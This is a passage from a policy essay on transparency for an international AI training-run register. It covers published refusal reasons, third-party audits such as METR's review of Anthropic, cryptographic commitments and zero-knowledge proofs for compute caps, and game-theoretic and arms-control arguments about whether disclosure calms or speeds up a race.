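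Deciding when two training runs are essentially identical would be difficult, because a developer could cut the permitted compute by a tenth or swap some of the data. To recognise the altered run, officials in other countries would need to know its purpose, its size, any existing model it builds on and the proposed safeguards. Companies in those countries would be interested in all of these details.

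Outsiders also cannot tell how often one government approves what another has refused. An AI authority could publish a yearly count of such approvals with little risk to any applicant.

### What published reasons would do to AI applicants

Published reasons would make unequal treatment harder to hide. Suppose the authority refused a Brazilian company's protein model because too many employees could copy its parameters, then approved the French antibody model despite the same weakness. The Brazilian company could cite that refusal and demand an explanation.

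Publishing reasons would also build up precedents. The MIRI draft lets the director-general exempt whatever they consider safe, and a series of explained decisions would gradually show what counts as safe. Gabriela Lenarczyk, a legal researcher at the University of Copenhagen, calls drug refusals "a source of regulatory knowledge" in *Experts propose suggestions to improve transparency of FDA complete response letters* (Craven, 2026). AI precedents would become outdated much faster than medical ones, because the same compute produces a more capable model each year.

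Some reasons would be dangerous to publish. If the authority refused a model because it would predict which mutations help a virus evade vaccines, attackers could learn from a detailed explanation that experts expected the method to work. Publishing a refusal for weak security would not reveal a method, though it might attract thieves if the company had other valuable models.

Disclosure is also harder on a refused developer than on a successful one, because both reveal something about their future models but only the successful one gets to train. Rivals outside the agreement could copy the refused plan without the exemption that rivals inside it would presumably need. This is a good reason to delay publishing the purpose of a refused run, and sometimes the applicant's name.

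Fear of embarrassment might deter companies from applying. This would be welcome if it discouraged frivolous requests, but not if it led companies to train in secret or split a run into pieces below the threshold. Drug regulation offers little evidence on this, because a company cannot legally sell a new medicine without applying, whereas an AI developer can profit from a model that it uses only internally. Not every applicant fears publicity, though. In February 2026 the drug company Disc published its rejection letter when it announced the refusal, and its chief executive told investors that the company was proud to be part of the new standard (BioSpace's *FDA’s CRL transparency policy is boosting biopharma accountability*).

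Officials may write differently for a public audience. Dickos and colleagues worry that FDA staff will soften their letters or leave things out, when applicants need blunt criticism to fix a problem. They also note that a letter gives only the agency's side. An AI authority could publish a short reply from the applicant beside its decision. It could also publish the original request, much as the Stockholm Convention publishes governments' reasons for requesting extensions, but this would expose far more of the developer's plans.

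### Full reasons, summaries and codes

Suppose a start-up wants to use 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train a model that designs viruses to carry genes into patients' cells, and the authority refuses. The full decision might take twenty pages to describe how somebody could misuse the model, what is wrong with the plan for filtering its data and where the company's security is weak. A two-sentence summary might state that the model could help design harmful viruses and that the company could not protect it from a capable thief. With reason codes, the entry might read "B1, S3", where B1 stands for biological misuse and S3 for poor protection against theft.

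| | Full reasons | Summary | Codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest example | FDA letters | EMA questions and answers | EU arms export reports |
| Can readers compare two similar requests? | Yes, unless heavily redacted | Roughly | Hardly |
| Can readers spot patterns across many decisions? | Only after much reading | With some work | Easily |
| Risk of revealing dangerous or commercial details | High | Moderate | Low |
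| Work for the authority | Line-by-line redaction | A page or so of writing | Very little |

Codes for refusal reasons are more informative when their categories are narrow. Pennings and colleagues sorted the European agency's objections into four groups: manufacturing, laboratory and animal studies, clinical evidence, and regulatory matters. All 16 refused drugs had clinical problems, so a register using only these four codes would have put the clinical code on every refusal. Narrower categories showed differences among the 31 withdrawn applications, of which 23 had a badly designed study, 20 had too little evidence of efficacy and 12 raised safety concerns.

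Vague categories can also cover a large share of the reasons. Hitsch and Seifert coded 1,040 objections and comments and put 245 of them under "outstanding issues raised by the EMA", which could mean almost anything. An AI authority with a code for "other security concerns" would be tempted to use it for any refusal it did not want to explain. The European researchers could at least read the reports behind their codes, but readers of a register that contained only codes would have to trust the authority's choice of code.

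A short summary with codes therefore seems best for most refusals. The applicant would receive the full decision privately, which would also let officials be blunt. Lenarczyk and her co-authors want the FDA to publish its letters by a set deadline, with neutral summaries and searchable data. They also recommend the European practice, in which companies must justify each proposed redaction and the agency has the final say. An AI authority could show the applicant a draft summary and allow a week for objections, so that a dispute over one sentence would not hold up the entry for months.

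If even a summary would help an attacker, the authority could publish only the codes and note that it had withheld the rest. Favouritism would be easy to hide in these cases, because almost nobody could question a claim of danger. Officials from several member states, including some states with no competing developer, should therefore be able to read the full reasons.

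## Auditors and cryptographic proofs in place of publication

When an authority withholds the details of a run or its reasons for a refusal, most people have to trust it. An auditor can read the secret material and publish a conclusion. The authority can also publish a code or a mathematical proof that lets anyone check one narrow fact about material they can't see. AI companies experimented with both in the autumn of 2026.

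### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

Anthropic argued for auditors in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The company wants to be publicly accountable, but some of the information behind its safety decisions could help malicious actors, and some, such as details of compute and training, is commercially sensitive. It therefore gives outside evaluators deep access and lets them publish their evidence and conclusions.

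The evaluation group METR was the first to get this access. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment but could use Anthropic's models free of charge. The team saw test scores for unreleased models, training metrics and internal forecasts. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

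METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Benchmark scores alone gave a figure of 1.9, and other reasonable ways of analysing them gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR also based its conclusion on evidence it could not publish.

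Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. In return, METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended heavily on the redacted material. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. It includes a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing the secret information.

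These terms were better than those for a smaller review METR published two weeks earlier. Anthropic could veto the whole text of that review (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The company made no redactions, but the reviewers worked only from its internal risk report.

Deep access did reveal something outsiders could not have found. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic stated that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and conceded that the true figure might be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from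 the models Anthropic had in July was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold. It is encouraging that an auditor could publish such a disagreement with the company it was auditing.

Readers still can't check METR's reasoning. Much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and METR's own team was not unanimous. METR admitted that readers would have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic also redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, which bears on whether the acceleration will continue. He would accept the redactions if there would otherwise be no report, but he thinks Congress should see the whole report.

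Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had raised a more general objection in a personal capacity that September. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that there are no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI, and that companies do not make standardised claims about this risk that an auditor could confirm or refute. Cotra adds that the field cannot develop proper standards if everyone relies on evaluators' private judgement.

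This objection is weaker for some of the questions a register raises. To check whether a run used less than 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, an auditor compares a measurement with a limit, and two competent auditors should get nearly the same answer. Whether a proposed model is safe enough to deserve an exemption is much closer to the question METR faced, so readers would have more reason to want the evidence as well as the verdict.

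### The exchange with Parliament

On 27 November Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, asked Anthropic for the unredacted report. Pip White, the company's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December. White (2026), in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, wrote that the missing information was highly commercially sensitive and could help other AI developers move faster. White accepted that the redactions make it hard for others to verify METR's work and called this a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess. White added that Anthropic broadly agrees with METR's findings and has called for AI development to slow down.

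Byrne (2026) narrowed the request in a reply with the same date and title. He recognised the case for not publishing the material, but argued that Anthropic could still show it to a committee in confidence, and asked for a copy on that basis by 11 December. His committee has a duty to scrutinise AI and needs evidence to judge the risks to the country. He added that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies put competition ahead of public safety.

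Byrne has the stronger argument so far, because White's reason concerns what competitors might learn, and a confidential copy would not go to them. Anthropic could reply that politicians sometimes leak. Parliamentary privilege would protect a member who read a secret figure aloud in the chamber. A supervised reading room, like the one where MPs read the government's unpublished Brexit analyses in 2017, would reduce the risk.

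The dispute arose because the company under audit had the final say over what everyone else could read. A treaty could give that decision to the authority and require the developer to justify each redaction, as European drug companies must. The treaty could also name in advance the legislatures or governments that may see a full audit.

### Auditing how a company uses its chips

Computing power is easier to audit than the pace of research. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, proposes that AI companies regularly report how they divide their computing power among AI research, safety research and serving customers, and that outside auditors check the reports. Lifland belongs to the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe how the reporting and auditing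 would work.

The company first logs every job on its chips, with the type of chip, the hours used and the dates. For a research job, it also records the owner, the code, the datasets and any other jobs that this one started. For a job that serves customers, it records the model, the account and whether the conversation will be used for training.

Next, the company converts the hours on different chips into a common unit, such as H100-equivalents. AI systems and human reviewers sort the research by whether it improves the models' capabilities. The capabilities category is deliberately broad, so it includes projects that improve both safety and capabilities. The company also estimates how much of its capacity sat idle.

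It then publishes a summary, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor verifies it. Dean and Larsen give an imaginary example of a company that is not holding back:

| Use | Share of compute |
|---|---|
| Research on capabilities | 64% |
| Other research | 4% |
| Serving customers | 19% |
| Serving customers, where the output feeds into training | 2% |
| Detecting misuse | 4% |
| Idle | 7% |

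The first and fourth rows together total 66 percent. In a second example, where the company has agreed to slow down, capabilities research takes only 20 percent and serving customers takes 51 percent.

The summary would also cover the method, the likely error and any discrepancies that the auditor could not resolve. It would describe a random sample of perhaps 30 projects from the "other research" category, chosen in proportion to the compute they used. If a tenth of that compute really went to capabilities research, the chance that the sample included at least one such project would be 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96 percent. If the share were a fiftieth, the chance would be about 45 percent.

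Dean and Larsen would first put the disclosure in the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires, although that law lets companies redact. They want to move it as soon as possible to a document in which false statements carry real liability, such as a company's financial reports.

Lifland thinks public disclosure is desirable but less necessary than the audit, because a regulator or another government can enforce a limit using figures that only it sees. But he thinks publication would help turn a verification system into an actual slowdown. He also wants to slow research into better training methods, which an allocation report would cover but a register of exempted runs would not.

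For a single exempted run, the detailed log would be far more useful than the published percentages. The developer could tag every job with its exemption number, and the auditor could add up the hours and publish only whether the run stayed within the permitted total, without disclosing chip counts.

The company-wide percentages are too coarse for this. Dean and Larsen estimate that stricter auditing could limit the error to about 6 percent, even if companies tried hard to cheat. For a company with 500,000 H100s, 6 percent is 30,000 chips, which could do about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 30 days at 40 percent utilisation. That is about 30 times the limit in the MIRI draft treaty.

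### Anthropic's September snapshot

In September, Anthropic published a simple version without an outside audit. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives figures for the allocation of computing power, the share of AI research that AI carries out, and the oversight of AI agents. The company planned to have outside evaluators monitor such measures.

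The allocation figures cover the week of 13 to 20 July, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic cautioned that safety research often needs much less computing power than training a frontier model, so safety's share of compute understates the effort that goes into it, and a low share would be poor evidence of neglect.

The choice of week is a bigger weakness. A company that picks its own week can pick a flattering one, and a training run that began on 21 July would not appear in these figures. Dean and Larsen propose fortnightly reports that cover the whole year, which would close this gap.

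Another reason to want an auditor is that AI systems may do the classifying. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 research tasks from July and estimated that by August Claude was leading about 26 percent of the company's AI research, up from less than 1 percent in February. One copy of Claude investigated how people did the tasks, and another judged how automated the tasks were. Dean and Larsen would also have AI systems help sort jobs, so an auditor would need to re-sort a sample independently.

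### Sealing an entry

Cryptography can reduce how much readers need to trust the authority or its auditors. Suppose the public register shows the defence laboratory's virus model, which has a cap of 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, only as a blank entry, exemption 27, with the date 3 March 2030. The authority has a private file with the laboratory's name, the purpose, the cap and the dates.

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short code. The widely used SHA-256 always produces 64 characters. Changing one comma in the file changes the code completely. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same code, or to reconstruct a file from its code.

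The authority adds a long random number to the private file, calculates the hash of the result and prints it beside the blank entry. The printed hash is called a cryptographic commitment. When the period of secrecy ends, the authority publishes the file and the random number. Anyone can then recalculate the hash, and if it matches the printed one, the file is the one that existed in March 2030.

The random number prevents guessing. Without it, an outsider could list 50 possible laboratories, 100 purposes and 1,000 caps, and an ordinary computer could hash and check all five million combinations in seconds. The authority could also seal each field separately, which would let it reveal the laboratory's name in one year and the purpose in another.

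The commitment ties exemption 27 to a particular laboratory, purpose and size from the start, so a government could not later use it to cover a different run. An authority could still seal twenty plausible entries in advance in case one of them fit a later run. To prevent this, a treaty could require the authority to open every sealed entry to inspectors by a set date, and the inspectors would then notice any entries that did not correspond to a run.

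### A log that nobody can quietly rewrite

The authority might also delete an entry or insert one with a false date. Website security had a similar problem. A bank's website identifies itself to a browser with a certificate issued by one of many certificate authorities. In 2011 an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and issued false certificates for Google and other sites. The certificates were used to spy on people in Iran. Google engineers responded with Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs whose operators can add certificates but cannot remove them unnoticed.

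Suppose a register built in the same way has four sealed entries, numbered 25 to 28. The authority hashes each one. It joins the hashes of 25 and 26 and hashes the pair, then does the same with 27 and 28. Finally, it joins the two new hashes and hashes them to get a single code, called the root. If anybody alters entry 25, the root changes, and everyone who saved the old root can tell.

To prove that exemption 27 is in the log, the authority supplies the hash of 28 and the joint hash of 25 and 26. A reader combines these with the hash of 27 and checks that the result matches the root. The number of hashes needed grows slowly with the size of the log, so a proof for a log with a million entries needs only about 20. A similar short proof shows that a later version of the log still contains all the earlier entries in the same order.

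A register with a few dozen exemptions a year would hardly need such efficiency, because readers could download every code and keep a copy. The root would be useful mainly for diplomacy, because a dishonest authority might show one version of the log to China and another to India. If all member states had to sign the same root each week, they would soon discover the discrepancy.

Certificate Transparency has exposed misconduct. In 2015 Google's staff used its logs to find a certificate for google.com that Google had never requested. The security company Symantec had issued it during internal testing. Symantec first reported 23 test certificates, but Google quickly found more in the logs, and the total eventually passed 2,600.

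However, those logs show the certificates themselves, so Google could recognise its own name. A log of sealed exemptions contains only codes, so the public could notice a missing or altered entry but couldn't tell whether an exemption was suspicious. Inspectors with access to the files would have to identify suspicious exemptions.

### Proving that a run stayed under its cap

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a reader that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The defence laboratory could use one to show that it kept to its cap without publishing how much compute it used.

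Suppose that inspectors measure compute in units of 10²³ FLOP, so the cap is 50, and that the laboratory actually used 42. It publishes a commitment to that number in the form

C = gˣ × hʳ (mod p)

where x is the amount used, r is a secret random number, and g, h and p are large public numbers. Readers cannot work out x from C, and the laboratory cannot later claim a different x. Multiplying two such commitments gives a commitment to the sum of the two amounts. The laboratory can therefore commit to its usage on each day of the twelve-day run, and anyone can multiply the twelve commitments to get one for the total.

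The proof then goes as follows:

1. Anyone can divide g⁵⁰ by C. The result is a commitment to the unused allowance, 50 − 42 = 8, although only the laboratory knows that the number is 8.
2. The laboratory writes 8 as six binary digits, 001000, and publishes a separate commitment to each digit.
3. For each digit, it proves that the hidden number is either 0 or 1. It does this by answering an unpredictable numerical challenge that it could answer only if one of the two were true. The answer looks the same in both cases.
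4. Readers check that the six digits, counted as 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1, combine into the commitment from the first step.

Six binary digits can only represent numbers from 0 to 63, so the unused allowance cannot be negative and the run must have stayed within its cap. If the laboratory had used 53 units, the unused allowance would be −3, which no choice of digits could represent. An ordinary computer can produce and check such a proof in well under a second. With a small change, the method also works when the cap is secret.

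The proof covers only the numbers the laboratory committed to. If the laboratory used six units one day and entered three, the proof would still succeed. Another source, such as an inspector who reads a meter or a chip that signs its own usage record, has to supply or check the daily figures. But anyone who trusts the inspector's meter readings might as well trust the inspector's statement that the run stayed under its cap. The proof is most useful when several parties hold parts of the data and do not trust one another.

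### A design for secret court orders

The closest existing design comes from American surveillance law. Judges approve many requests for people's electronic data under seal, and often forbid the technology company involved from telling its customer. *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (Frankle, Park and colleagues, 2018) shows how the public could keep some check on these sealed requests.

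In that design, the judge posts a commitment to each order in a public log, along with the date the seal expires. The public cannot read the order yet, but can tell if the court fails to release it on time or releases a different text. The investigators post commitments to what they asked for, and the company posts commitments to what it handed over. Each can prove in zero knowledge that its actions were consistent with the order.

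For AI, the authority would replace the judge, the developer would replace the investigators, and the data-centre operator would replace the company. The operator would commit to the chip-hours it supplied and the developer to those it used, and a proof would show that the two figures match. A developer would then need the operator's help to hide an oversized run, so this protection disappears if the developer owns the data centre.

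Frankle and colleagues also use secure multi-party computation to let courts publish joint statistics without pooling their secret data. Suppose three national authorities have granted 4, 1 and 7 exemptions. Each splits its number into three random parts that add up to it, keeps one part and sends one to each of the others. The first might split 4 into 9, −8 and 3. Each authority then adds up the three parts it holds and publishes the result. The three published numbers add up to 12, but no authority has learned another's figure.

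This would suit a treaty that left exemptions to national governments. It would add little under the MIRI draft, because a single body would grant every exemption and could count them itself. Frankle and colleagues found that their methods ran fast enough for the whole federal judiciary, but no court appears to have adopted them.

### Proofs about the training itself

The methods so far cover statements about a run, such as its total compute. A proof of what happened during the run would be much more powerful. For example, proving that the developer trained this model on this dataset and nothing else could expose a diverted run without showing anyone the data.

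Researchers have made more progress on proving which model produced an answer. In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype that lets a company commit to a model and then prove that each response came from it. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests that such proofs could help verify limits on the pace of AI development. A register could include a commitment to the finished antibody model, and the French company could later prove that its customers were using that model rather than a version trained further. But the company could still keep an altered copy for its own use.

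Proofs require a lot of computation, with an overhead of 70 to 95 times for inference, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. Training is harder to prove than inference because the proof has to cover every adjustment to the parameters as well as the predictions. Even at 70 times the computation of the training run, a proof for the antibody model would occupy its 2,000 chips for more than eight years.

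Systems that prove training directly have worked only on small models. Kaizen, which Abbaszadeh and colleagues described in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2024), needed about 15 minutes to prove one training step of an image model with 10 million parameters. DeepSeek-V3 has about 67,000 times as many parameters, and a full run takes very many steps.

Repeating a computation takes far less computing power than proving it cryptographically. In *Verde* (2025), Arun and colleagues have two parties run the same training. If the results differ, a referee compares their saved hashes to find the first point of disagreement and redoes only that operation. For a run of a million steps, about 20 comparisons would be enough to find the step. Both computers must produce exactly the same numbers. Different chips normally don't, so the researchers wrote software to make them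 match. The second party also has to see the code and data, which a developer is unlikely to allow if that party works for a rival government.

Inspectors could instead repeat small parts of the run on the developer's premises. Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes that the developer keep a detailed training record, with regular checkpoints, and that inspectors rerun randomly chosen stretches between them. If the record were false for 5 percent of the stretches, checking 60 of them would give about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one false stretch. Rerunning samples seems the most practical option for large models, and it fits the MIRI draft, which already gives inspectors access to the code, data and checkpoints.

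### Runs that nobody recorded

Cryptography can expose an altered record, but none of these methods can show that every run is in the register. If a developer trains a model without the authority's knowledge, every hash will still match, the log will be in order and every proof will succeed. The same is true if the authority grants a favour verbally and keeps no record of it.

Certificate Transparency avoids this problem because browsers enforce logging. Since 2018 Google's Chrome has rejected newly issued public certificates that lack evidence of logging, so an unlogged certificate is of little use. AI chips could in principle refuse a large job unless the operator supplied proof of a register entry. That would require hardware that rival governments all trusted, which the millions of chips already in use lack. A developer might also split a run into jobs that each looked too small to need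 an entry.

Auditors could instead account for how the chips are used. Lifland notes that they must confirm the reported uses and rule out hidden computing power elsewhere. Suppose a site has 10,000 H100s and its logs account for 92 percent of their time. The remaining 8 percent is equivalent to 800 chips, which could do about 8 × 10²³ FLOP in 30 days. That is just below the threshold at which the MIRI draft bans new runs, but well within the range where a developer needs approval.

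Shavit proposes that chips occasionally save a record of the model they are training, so that inspectors could examine a random sample of chips and match each record to a declared run. This works only for chips that inspectors know about. To find the rest, inspectors would need sales and shipping records from the few companies that make AI chips, as well as satellite images and whistleblowers.

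## Does publication reassure rivals or speed up a race?

A government that suspects a rival of secret training may start some of its own. A register that helped to show the rival was complying would remove that motive. But it would also tell governments what their rivals have permission to train, and a government that saw a rival pulling ahead might hurry to catch up. Which effect is stronger depends mainly on whether outsiders can check the entries, how close the rivals are, and how much a small lead is worth.

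### What an empty search is worth

Suppose India thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a rival state is carrying out a secret run. Its analysts look for activity that no entry in the register explains. This search would expose a secret run, if there were one, 60 percent of the time. For simplicity, assume the search never raises a false alarm.

The analysts find nothing. In 100 situations like this one, 30 would involve a secret run, and the search would miss 12 of those. The other 70 would involve no secret run, so the search would find nothing in 82 cases. A secret run would exist in 12 of those 82, or about 15 percent, which is half of India's earlier estimate of 30 percent.

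If nobody could check the entries, a search would be equally likely to find nothing whether or not there was a secret run, so the estimate would stay at 30 percent. The table shows how much the estimate depends on the quality of the search.

| Chance that the search exposes a secret run | India's estimate after finding nothing |
|---|---|
| 0% | 30% |
| 10% | 28% |
| 30% | 23% |
| 60% | 15% |
| 90% | 4% |

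A state hiding a run would choose the site and methods that outsiders were worst at detecting, so the true figure may be nearer the top of the table than the analysts believe. Repeating the search would help less than it seems, because analysts who overlooked a building in March would probably overlook it again in June.

A change in India's estimate matters only if it affects what India does. If India would start its own secret programme whenever its estimate was above 20 percent, a fall to 15 percent would prevent the programme, but a fall to 28 percent would not.

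The search also had an 18 percent chance of exposing a run, which would have raised India's estimate to 100 percent. India's expected estimate across both outcomes is still 30 percent. A checkable register therefore reassures rivals only about states that are complying, which gives those states a good reason to want one.

False alarms would complicate this. If the search falsely indicated a secret run in 10 percent of the cases where there was none, only 72 percent of alarms would correspond to real violations.

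### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) makes the best-known argument that information can be dangerous. In its model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, set at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins.

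The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A working AI is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to each losing team, where e stands for enmity. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone, so when e is 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, the point at which no team could do better by changing its own safety level. With two teams, the result depends on what they know:

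- If neither team knows any capabilities, even its own, both choose s = µ ÷ 2e.
- If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses s = c ÷ (1 + e).
- If all capabilities are public, the leader chooses s = Δ ÷ e, where Δ is its lead over the other team.

In each case s cannot go above 1.

For example, let µ be 2 and e be 1, and give one team a capability of 1.3. If it knows only its own capability, it chooses a safety level of 0.65, so there is a 35 percent chance of disaster if it wins. Now suppose both capabilities become public, and the other team has 1.0. If the leader stayed at 0.65, its rival could overtake it by choosing any safety level below 0.35. The leader would lower its own safety level in response, and the two would keep undercutting each other until the rival was at zero and the leader at 0.3, which doubles the chance of disaster to 70 percent.

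If the other team's capability had been only 0.2, the leader could have taken every precaution and still won, and the chance of disaster would have fallen to zero. Public information makes close races more dangerous and lopsided races safer. The next table averages over all the capabilities two teams might have.

| Enmity (e) | Range of capability (µ) | Risk if nobody knows | Risk if each knows its own | Risk if all are public |
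|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

The third column is of little practical use, since governments have a fair idea of what their own laboratories can do. Publication would move governments from the fourth column towards the fifth. This increases the risk in the first two rows but reduces it in the last, where capability matters less and cutting corners matters more. Armstrong and colleagues mention this exception but conclude that information generally increases the danger.

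The model leaves out most of what a moratorium would involve, including a treaty, inspectors, penalties and any way for teams to agree to slow down. Armstrong and colleagues concede in a footnote that secrecy can make it harder for teams to build the trust they need for an agreement. Rivals would also learn much less from a register than teams learn in the model, because permitted FLOP is a poor guide to capability.

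### When a small lead decides less

In that model the team with the higher score always wins, however narrow its lead. Real research involves luck, and Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allow for this. In their version, a state whose score is higher by d wins with probability

P = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−md))

where m measures how decisive a lead is. With a lead of 0.1, a state wins about 52 percent of the time if m is 1, 65 percent if m is 6, and 99 percent if m is 50.

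When m is extremely large, the model reduces to the earlier one, and the two papers' results match. If the states are also very hostile and their capabilities can vary widely enough, public information is more dangerous than private information. As m falls, the results differ, and public information becomes safer. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that this switch happens when m is about 6, with µ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9. When m is close to zero, no state gives up any safety, because doing so would hardly improve its odds of winning. In both papers, states are at least as safe when they don't know even their own capabilities.

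The switch happens because close rivals race harder once they know they are close, while distant rivals relax. If luck plays a large part, close rivals gain little by cutting corners, so the relaxing effect is stronger.

A large gap might not calm every rival. *Safety Not Guaranteed* studies when states use a new technology before they know how to make it safe. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the lagging state is not very capable, the lagging state uses a risky technology only if it catches up. But Emery-Xu and colleagues report that in this model a larger gap increases the risk when hostility is high. A state that expects to lose, and dreads losing, has less reason to be careful.

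These conditions are rather worrying for AI. Chinese developers are only months behind American ones, and relations are poor. If AI keeps speeding up AI research, a small lead could grow, which would make the race more decisive. So far, though, leads have not lasted long. Nobody has a good way to measure m for AI, and governments would act on their beliefs about it.

### Missiles, satellites and a secret bomb

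Fear of a rival's hidden progress has driven weapons programmes before. Albert Einstein said in 1947 that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one.

The "missile gap" of the 1950s is a similar case. In October 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force estimated that the Soviet Union might have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959. The United States tested its first in 1958 and built more as fast as it could. By 1961, when it discovered that it had overestimated the Soviet arsenal, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues.

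Satellites did much to correct the error. American spy planes had found no large missile force, but they had photographed only part of the Soviet Union. The first film from a Corona satellite came back in August 1960, and by September 1961 American intelligence had cut its estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. An accurate count that outsiders could check might have saved both countries a lot of money if it had come three years earlier. Khrushchev's boasts were also public, but nobody could check them, and they made matters worse.

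However, the correction did not stop the buildup. The United States had more than 1,000 of the missiles by 1965. The government had already placed many of the orders, and President Kennedy had campaigned on the missile gap. The truth did not reassure Moscow either. In October 1961 Roswell Gilpatric, a senior Pentagon official, announced how far ahead the United States was. Some historians think the announcement helped persuade Khrushchev to send missiles to Cuba the following year.

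The launch of Sputnik, the first satellite, is a more direct example of disclosure speeding up a rival. Both governments had announced satellite plans in 1955, and President Eisenhower had not treated the American one as urgent. After the Soviet launch in October 1957, he made it a priority. An American launch failed that December, and another succeeded in January. The Soviet launch caused far more alarm than the announced plan had. A notice that a state may train a certain model is more like the plan, so it might provoke rivals less than a published test score or a demonstration of the finished model.

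Emery-Xu and colleagues also give an example of secrecy preventing a race. South Africa hid its nuclear weapons programme, finished its first bomb in 1979 and had six by 1990. Its rivals did not know how far it had got and did not race to match it. But this is a poor example for a moratorium to follow, since South Africa did what such an agreement would exist to prevent. The three researchers chose their cases to illustrate their model, so the cases do not really test it.

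### Monitoring that reveals too much

In early 1963 Khrushchev offered the United States three inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, but the United States wanted seven. Inspections were needed because seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but inspectors might also be spies. The two sides never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests.

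In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that the tension between transparency and security explains most failures to limit weapons. In their model, one state can arm in secret and another can monitor it. Monitoring must be good enough to deter cheating, but it also exposes bases, weaknesses and other secrets. If it exposes too much, the monitoring state would do better to exploit what it has learned than to keep the agreement. A deal is possible only if some level of monitoring deters cheating without exposing that much.

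As a secret run becomes more valuable, each side must reveal more to deter cheating, and a deal can become impossible. Suppose a state gains 10 from an undetected secret run and loses 15 if others catch it. It will comply if the chance of detection is above 10 ÷ 25, or 40 percent. If its generals will accept only disclosures that keep this chance below 50 percent, a deal is possible between 40 and 50 percent. If the gain from cheating doubles to 20, the chance of detection has to exceed 57 percent, which is more than the generals will accept.

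Coe and Vaynman's clearest example is Iraq, which had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections. They argue that Iraq feared the United States would use the information to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections therefore never reassured Washington, and this contributed to the invasion in 2003. Between the world wars, by contrast, the great powers limited large warships because spies could count them without inspections.

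Coe and Vaynman also find that if monitoring revealed only whether each side was complying, the two sides could always reach a deal, however tempting it was to cheat. This finding is the best theoretical argument for the narrow audits and proofs that AI researchers are developing.

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) applies the theory to an imaginary agreement in which the United States and China declare every large training run in advance. A data centre may train a permitted model while also doing intelligence or military work. Inspectors checking the size of a run might ask for chip counts, network traffic and records of use, which could also show them how quickly the country could mobilise its computing power. Even anonymous totals might reveal the timing of a laboratory's experiments if a rival collected them for long enough, and future AI systems may extract more from old data than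 anyone expects.

Daley worries that this could become a cycle in which a state that fears spying gives out less data, its rival becomes more suspicious and demands more access, and the fear of spying grows. Better analysis might not help, because it improves spying as well as detection. Daley proposes "filterability", which means building monitoring systems that separate the evidence of compliance from everything else and let the inspected state verify what they collected. Nobody has yet shown that this would work against a determined government.

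A public register that left out sites and chip counts would add little to this danger. The trade-off mainly affects the inspections that would make the register's entries believable.

Daley thinks advance declarations would appeal to both countries if neither expected a small lead to become permanent. If a lead could bring lasting dominance, the leader would prefer secrecy and refuse to take part. Emery-Xu and colleagues find public information most dangerous under a similar condition, so the leading state would probably not agree to publication when it could do the most harm.

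### Publicising a violation

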